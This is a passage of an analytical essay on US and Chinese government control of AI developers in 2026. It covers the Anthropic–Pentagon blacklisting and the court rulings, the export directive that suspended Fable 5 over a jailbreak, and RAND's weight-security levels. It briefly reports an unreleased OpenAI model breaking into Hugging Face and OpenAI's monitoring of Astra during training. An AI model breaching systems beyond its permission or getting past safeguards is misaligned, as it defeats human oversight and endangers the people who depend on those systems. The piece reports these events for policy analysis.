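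Anthropic refused each use for a different reason. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not have addressed his concern that AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

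On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated the company as a danger but its product as essential.

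At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defense contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter Anthropic received was far narrower than Hegseth's announcement. As he read it, contractors had to stop using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon.

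The demand for "all lawful uses" was a procurement condition. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been a compelled contract, but Hegseth never issued one. He probably had little need to, since he had told Anthropic at the February meeting that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed stronger safeguards than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It publicly commits the company to three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are the limits that had just got Anthropic blacklisted.

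The two companies wanted to enforce those limits differently. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid both uses outright. OpenAI's contract permits all lawful purposes and bars the model from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle relax that limit. OpenAI replies that the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous systems but none for the rules on human control.

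OpenAI puts more weight on its technical arrangements. Its models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them on a drone. The company also runs its own safety filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside military engineers. These arrangements give it some ability to notice misuse. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and could enforce its usage policy only through its contract.

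On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The ban addressed the gap Amodei had described the week before. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Officials accepted this wording three days after their dispute with Anthropic, so surveillance can hardly have been the only issue in that dispute. The two sides more likely disagreed over who would have the final say on disputed uses.

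Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic was offered and rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He spoke before the March additions, so his statement does not show that Anthropic rejected the final terms. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same deal and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated.

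### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Much of the litigation depended on differences in their wording. The main defense statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" one.

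On August 27, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had abandoned the central claim of its risk assessment, that Anthropic kept a back door into models it had delivered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also held the Defense Production Act threat against the Pentagon, reasoning that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have proposed to make Claude compulsory.

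The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the challenge under the 2018 act, was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a weapon system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds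 Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant "manipulate" to refer to hostile or deceptive conduct, because the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat.

The consequences of Katsas's reasoning favor her reading. His reasoning would seem to cover OpenAI too, since OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests and its contract leaves it in control of its safety filters. The National Law Review observes that the reasoning could even reach an ordinary software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. The evidence that Claude had failed government users was also thin. In California the government's lawyers repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers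 for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem after learning of it.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin found that the Pentagon wanted to make a public example of a critic. The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business, a ban that Lin held he had no authority to impose. As the rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contractors' work for the department but may not order a general boycott.

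Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the panel had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

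That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to an interview excerpt in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are far broader than the two uses in the court record.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so a developer with enough other customers can evidently refuse the Pentagon and survive. The Pentagon also found it hard to do without Claude. CNBC reported that the military used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

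### Mythos and the order that took Fable 5 offline

The government's response to Claude Mythos Preview shows that the blacklist poorly reflected its view of Anthropic. In April 2026, the company withheld Mythos from general sale because of the model's hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. According to The Cairo Review, by early June the NSA, part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency.

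Mythos also affected policy. The administration asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing before release, according to The Nation Thailand's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models*. In late May the White House pulled back its executive order on voluntary review, then issued a slightly different version in June.

The order ruled out licensing, but within weeks the government was using something close to a licensing power. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. On June 12, the company received an export control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export.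 Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The directive gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted the government. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision because nobody had clear authority to make one.

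The models returned on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick applied the term to the interests of a state, whereas AI researchers usually use it to mean making a model behave as its makers or users intend.

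The Commerce Department's order showed stronger government control than any other event in 2026. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts, but it obeyed the Commerce Department the same day. The power to restrict exports formally covers only what foreigners may have, but in practice it worked as an off switch, because a company that sells to the whole world cannot easily sort its users by nationality overnight.

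### Reviews, study proposals and a task force

OpenAI went through the voluntary process with Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its hacking ability. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman stressed that the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it", and called it productive.

Formally, this is voluntary review, the weakest of the seven forms, but every developer now knows how quickly the Commerce Department can take a model off the market. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what reviewers may ask for or what would happen if they disliked what they found. The most informative case would be a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway.

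In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models and prepare options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A later draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn used the same phrase, which The Cairo Review treats as an early sign of contingency planning. Studying nationalization would not give officials any power over developers. The testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have more effect, because developers could not deploy an advanced model without taking part, which would amount to licensing.

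The administration has preferred agreements to regulation. On September 29, the White House announced an accord with leading developers, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, risk assessments and monitoring for dangerous abilities (Mundo Now, *Trump Creates New Federal Force for Superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic took part. An executive order signed the same day replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but this does not show that the government shares insiders' forecasts of superintelligence.

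On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, whose memorandum had justified the blacklisting of Anthropic. They report directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Qazinform's *Trump announces Super Intelligence Force to coordinate US AI policy*.

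The Super Intelligence Force is a committee with 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play, according to Reuters reporting relayed in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will also consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing powers. None of these tasks gives officials control over a developer. Clayton emphasized speed, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

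### Controls on researchers and companies in China

China offers better evidence than the United States for the idea that scientists become state assets. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might give away secrets or that the US might detain them. Soon after, The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek, one of China's best AI developers, could no longer travel freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

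Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Beijing opened a review of the sale, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. The next month, the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal. The reports of the travel ban rely largely on unnamed sources, but the order was public.

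The seven forms in the range all concern companies, so travel limits fall outside it. A state that cannot easily run a developer may still be able to stop the developer's researchers from leaving. The United States has done nothing comparable. The closest example was a rule that briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using a model the company had made.

Beijing has mostly continued to steer companies. The Cairo Review describes officials pushing state-owned enterprises to invest in computing power, and a new five-year plan that provides for government purchases of computing services and national monitoring of AI. It found no evidence that Chinese developers were deeply involved in military work, whereas Claude was already in use on classified American networks. It predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if a developer became indispensable and still resisted official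 guidance. Anthropic in February 2026 fit that description better than any known Chinese company.

China and the United States also each treat the other's conduct as a reason for more control. Chinese analysts have cited the Anthropic dispute as proof that the US government will not let a company's values override national security, while many American analysts regard Chinese developers as already effectively nationalized. Forecasts of state control could help bring it about if officials on both sides act on these views.

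### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | State of events in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman: a grave threat forces Washington to take over OpenAI | Has not happened |
| Aschenbrenner: Washington's mood turns somber in 2026 or 2027 | Partly came, over hacking; the White House still stresses winning |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading developers merged | Not yet due; no sign of a merger |
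| "AI 2027": China gathers its AI researchers in one state-backed effort in 2026 | Has not happened; Beijing steers separate companies |
| "AI 2027": the president stops short of nationalization and tightens a defense contract in 2027 | Came early and in another form, since the terms concerned use, not security |
| "AI 2027": officials get a real say in decisions in October 2027 | Came early, in June 2026, for 19 days |
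| March 2025 post: officials quietly ask to follow developers' progress, without involving Congress | Largely came, as voluntary review |
| Altman, March 2026: a government AGI project is unlikely on the current trajectory | Holds so far |

The least dramatic forecast, in the March 2025 post, has been the most accurate. The post predicted informal requests, and the administration's unpublished review process comes close to that. The triggers were a contract clause and then a possible jailbreak, not Chinese espionage as Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027" predicted. According to the Cairo Review, secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos may have influenced the June directive but was unlikely to have been a main cause.

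Officials also acted earlier than the scenarios predicted, and on a smaller scale. That makes it seem less likely that governments will fail to notice AI until it is too late, at least for dangers as familiar as hacking. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would recognize an intelligence explosion inside a developer, which might happen without a product launch to react to.

Three months after Katrina Mulligan's assurance that OpenAI controls which models it deploys, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from deploying certain models. Mulligan was speaking only about OpenAI's contracts, but her statement did not hold for developers in general.

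### Takeover or procurement

According to jhallard, the Pentagon dispute began a long negotiation over who controls a strategic technology. Kalash goes further and argues that nationalization has already begun, because it starts with subsidies, export controls, dependence on government contracts and public shareholdings. He counts India as an example, since the state may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. His definition is so broad that it is hard to test against events.

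The opposite reading is that the Pentagon was a customer insisting on a product it could rely on. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a company supplying something the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. By this reasoning, no army would buy artillery from a manufacturer that wanted a say in where to aim it. Anthropic replies that it never sought a say in particular operations and that it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

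Procurement explains the argument over "all lawful uses" well enough, but not the attempted boycott, since a dissatisfied customer normally buys from someone else. Nor does it explain the Fable 5 directive, in which the government acted as a regulator and stopped a company from selling to the public. The takeover reading predicts more control than the government kept. In June officials had a frightening model, a cooperative company and an open-ended legal instrument, but they restored access within three weeks.

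The evidence is mixed on whether a developer can still withhold or release a model against the government's wishes. Anthropic has successfully withheld one. Nine months after the deadline, it still had not agreed to the two uses, though it faced consequences for refusing. But it could not keep Fable 5 on sale when the government objected, and it is unclear whether any American developer could have. The government has therefore gained more power to block AI models than to force developers to provide them.

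That power is not yet permanent. The June directive applied to two models, and the executive order of the same month still rules out licensing. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the start of February 2027. If it recommends compulsory review before release, the government could turn its improvised June directive into a permanent veto over releases.

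## Security against theft by foreign governments

Insiders have worried about theft by foreign governments since soon after OpenAI was founded. The first precautions were the personal habits of a few executives. By 2026 the largest developers had published security standards that mention state attackers, though none of these companies promises to stop the most determined ones.

### Early precautions at OpenAI

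Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, wrote strategy papers on a computer cut off from the internet and circulated only printed copies. These precautions suggest that he expected a capable intruder, but they also protect against competitors, journalists and colleagues who forward emails, so they do not show whom he feared most.

Hao also reports that a stray USB stick made people at the company worry about infiltration. Security specialists take such objects seriously, so the worry was reasonable even if somebody had just dropped the stick.

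When Altman secretly searched for listening devices, he suspected Elon Musk, according to Hao. Musk's company Neuralink had worked in the same San Francisco building. The search suggests that Altman thought OpenAI's conversations were worth stealing, but it is not evidence that he expected a state to steal them. It also weakens the other two stories as evidence, since fear of Musk gave OpenAI a reason for secrecy unrelated to China.

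### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner explicitly named foreign states as a security threat. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes his account from a June 2024 podcast interview. While at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said the colleagues and leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

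The board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and the human resources department gave Aschenbrenner a formal warning. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the affair, relays his claim that the department said it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timetable he considered already public. He said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

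OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. The newspaper had just revealed that a hacker breached OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. He places the incident after a memo he wrote as an employee, so he may be talking about a different event. If he meant the same breach, his chronology is wrong.

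Aschenbrenner spoke on the record about things that happened to him, which makes his account better evidence than most. He also had a grievance, and he gave the interview the same week he published *Situational Awareness*, which argues that private companies cannot protect superintelligence. OpenAI does not deny that he raised concerns, but it disputes his account of why it fired him. Outsiders cannot settle that without the company's records.

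Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer asked him whether the US government should be involved in AGI and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. If he remembers this correctly, OpenAI was also worried about employees who might welcome state control.

### Interviews with insiders

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, collected similar complaints from several developers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that works on AI and national security. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at leading developers, intelligence professionals and former members of special forces. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer.

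In an earlier investigation, insiders said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that some executives shut down calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", since China was probably spying on everything it did. Another said that developers were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the US government. If these accounts are accurate, Chinese intelligence could know more about a new model than American officials do.

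The published evidence for these serious claims is thin. Most of the people making them are anonymous, and the authors have blacked out some passages. The public cases they cite include attempts to trick OpenAI staff into opening malicious messages, a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and the theft of a Microsoft key that unlocked customers' data. None of these involved the weights of a leading model. Weights have leaked at least twice, from Meta in 2023 and from the French developer Mistral in 2024, but neither leak had a known connection to a foreign government.

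The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against theft, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace and a company that noticed a theft might not announce it. But readers must take the claim of regular theft largely on trust. Harris and Harris also favor much deeper government involvement, though they acknowledge that most developers improved their security somewhat after the earlier investigation.

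A former OpenAI researcher disputed the view that executives underestimate espionage. He thought OpenAI's leaders knew that China could infiltrate the company and did not care, because slowing down to improve security might lose them the race to AGI, while neglecting it would bring at most a mild reprimand from the US government. He stressed that he was guessing. If he was right, expecting foreign theft is not enough to make leaders secure their company, and they must also expect serious consequences if they fail.

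### RAND's five security levels

The American research organization RAND (2024) gave developers a common scale for the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and defined five levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker that a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
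|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who are not aiming at the company | Standard commercial security products and a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Good practice throughout the company; weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Very limited access to weights; two independent layers of defense |
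| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage of weights; limits built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

The same intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND's fourth level covers operations that such a service can carry out more than a hundred times a year. The fifth covers its handful of highest-priority operations, which RAND compares to the work of about a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. A developer's existing security measures can therefore become inadequate because its newest model is a higher priority for a foreign government. Insiders who expect AGI to decide the balance of power should expect this to happen.

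RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only inside governments. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that studies only published incidents will miss many of the methods it most needs to resist. SL5 also demands protection equivalent to the US government's rules for its most closely held secrets, but a company cannot grant security clearances or consult intelligence files when vetting applicants.

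The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, government help would not be enough either. RAND's levels are best treated as informed estimates, since nobody can realistically test a company's defenses against the full effort of a foreign intelligence service.

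Engineers have since begun to turn SL5 into designs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built sites for running finished models, with limited outside connections and software that does not change. Companies can accept unchanging software much more easily when running a finished model than when developing the next one, because researchers change their code constantly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements for data centers.

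### From stopping criminals to stopping an intelligence service

A developer that meets SL3 keeps its weights in a few central stores, and the few employees with access can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. A dedicated team watches for disloyal or compromised staff, and outside experts regularly test the defenses. RAND's experts expect these measures to stop most criminals. The developer has to reach SL4 to stop the routine operations of a leading intelligence service.

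A developer would first have to stop relying on software for its most important protections. RAND assumes that a leading intelligence service knows of software flaws the manufacturers haven't discovered, so critical limits have to be built into the hardware. One limit caps how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. If the model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying the whole model takes about 230 days, but the connection can still carry more than 15,000 words of answers every second.

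These figures are only an illustration. A service with a hundred times as much traffic needs a limit a hundred times higher, which allows the model to be copied in little more than two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and severely harm legitimate use.

The company would also ban unauthorized devices, record every visit to the equipment and have staff hardware audited. It would vet its investors and occasionally test employees' integrity. The security team would need people who have dealt with intelligence services, and many such people presumably learned the work in government. The team would also need the authority to insist on a safeguard when managers wanted to release a product sooner.

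RAND warns that SL4 demands much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Those sacrifices would slow a developer down, and time is the resource it can least spare in a race. Banning unauthorized devices also doesn't stop people from sharing what they remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on an important research idea in a brief conversation, so developers that want to protect ideas have to watch their staff more closely or tell them less.

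### What developers promised in 2026

Anthropic has described the threat from states most openly. An archived version of its security goals in *Previous goals* (2026) acknowledges that the company may become a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". The ASL-3 safeguards for its strongest models aim to protect weights against most attackers, but not the most capable states.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It abandoned that approach in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning that some commitments only make sense if competitors match them, because a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind. Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's finding that SL5 was out of reach without government help, and complained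 that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that once AI can fully automate or greatly accelerate AI research, developers make a strong case that even groups backed by leading states cannot cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at SL4 and says it cannot commit to that unilaterally.

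SL4 may be too low for that purpose, since RAND designed it to defend against a state's routine operations. A 2024 reply to *The Checklist* raised the same objection. The post had predicted that the weights of transformative AI would be among the world's most sought-after resources, and the reply argued that a country would surely make stealing them a top priority.

Anthropic may also develop highly capable systems before it finishes its main security improvements. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but the target date for its main program of security improvements is July 1, 2027. The company has built prototypes of isolated working environments and plans to run some models in them soon, but it has put little effort into the corresponding physical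 security. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale more directly. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework acknowledges that states might want such a model, but argues that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for those that can fully automate it, provided that the whole field adopts SL4.

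Google DeepMind does state its reasoning, and it says its actual security may exceed these levels. However, the framework also lets it accept a lower level if other developers apply that level to similar models. If several developers follow that rule, the least secure of them can set the standard for all. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the tougher standard for misuse but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

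OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties security to the company's own measures of what a model can do. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. A critical analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. That gap began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework after this finding and after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers now have to guard against their own models as well as spies, and OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for risky actions during training.

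These documents describe aims, and outsiders know much less about the security developers have achieved. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a security researcher could give only a personal estimate of developers' current security levels because developers do not publish them. One incident at Anthropic suggests that attackers may not need the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors used several models without authorization, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They took no weights, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip.

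### Whether strong security brings government control closer

If foreign states make stealing advanced models a top priority, only security at roughly SL5 could stop them. SL5 probably requires the home government's help, and officials who protect a model may want a say in how the company uses it. On this argument, a developer that fears foreign theft is more likely to come under its own government's control.

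*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding to explain why the US government might seek greater control over AI, but does not judge whether it should. Harris and Harris go further and treat weak security as a reason for deeper state involvement, possibly including a national project. They quote a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, who thought that if legislators knew how compromised one developer might be, they would want to "shut this all down", by which he meant moving the most sensitive research out of the companies.

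The step from government help to government control is the easiest to dispute. RAND refers only to assistance. Intelligence agencies could warn developers about attacks, test their defenses and vet their staff without deciding which models they release. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Such a program could pay for research and set standards while the companies kept their models.

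But even this kind of help can give the government considerable power. If work on the best models required security clearances, the government would decide who could do it. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of researchers at leading American developers are Chinese nationals. Foreign citizens normally cannot get a US clearance, so a developer could lose many of its best people to a security rule even if no one had proposed nationalization. If officials also had to approve a data center before a model could run there, the arrangement would amount to licensing.

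Another objection is that developers can settle for less security. In its framework, Google DeepMind openly does so for models that assist cyberattacks, and Anthropic has promised less than it recommends. So far, developers who expect theft have done much more to plan the highest levels of protection than to put them in place. Competition explains much of this, since both companies say that the strongest measures make sense only if everyone adopts them. This also suggests a milder role for the state, which could require those measures of every developer by law without putting officials in charge of any of them.

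Governments cannot reliably protect AI research from theft either. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built with today's equipment could contain compromised Chinese parts. Moving the work into a government facility would not solve that problem, and gathering all the leading research in one place would give a successful spy far more to steal.

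The events of 2026 support the argument only weakly. On February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published its doubts about reaching the highest level of security alone. Officials later used their strongest powers against the company over other matters, and did not use them to make any developer meet SL4 or SL5.

RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state. It warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. Some of the measures it recommends could help a home government take control. Keeping the weights in a few guarded places, with access limited to a short list of people, makes it easier for officials to find what they would need to seize. But leaving the weights poorly protected gives those officials their best reason to step in.

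## Secrecy and the competing reasons for it

Security protects what a company has stored, while secrecy is a choice about what to tell other people, including competitors, customers, officials and the company's own directors. A developer can guard its model weights closely and still publish how it trained the model, or publish nothing and leave the weights on a badly protected server. Insiders have often defended secrecy by pointing to hostile governments, so what they withheld, and from whom, is some evidence of how much fear of those governments guided them.

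### How OpenAI became less open

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders promised to "freely collaborate" with other researchers, as James Vincent recalls in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. But in an email the month before, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

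A second qualification came within weeks of the launch, when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Musk on January 2, 2016 that open-sourcing AI (publishing it for anyone to use and modify) would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). Hassabis pointed to a blog essay about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very quickly becomes far more capable. Sutskever summarized the essay for Musk, Altman and Brockman as arguing that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one.

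Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

The recruitment remark matters because researchers build their reputations by publishing, and OpenAI could not match Google's pay. So at least two founders privately regarded openness as temporary and partly as a way to hire people. OpenAI (2024) released the email in a March 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected the company to open-source AGI. The post's main text stops quoting Sutskever just before the recruitment remark. The email does not mention any country, and the unscrupulous builder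 Sutskever describes could as easily be a company as a government.

In a January 2018 email to Musk, which OpenAI has published, Brockman wrote that OpenAI did not "encourage paper writing". He also called the moral high ground the organization's biggest tool, and said one way to keep it was to be "perceived as" a place that served the research community and kept others open by example.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The clause does not mention competition. It also gives no test for deciding what to withhold, so almost any later decision is compatible with it. The charter still has some legal weight. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they required the new corporation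 to adopt it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

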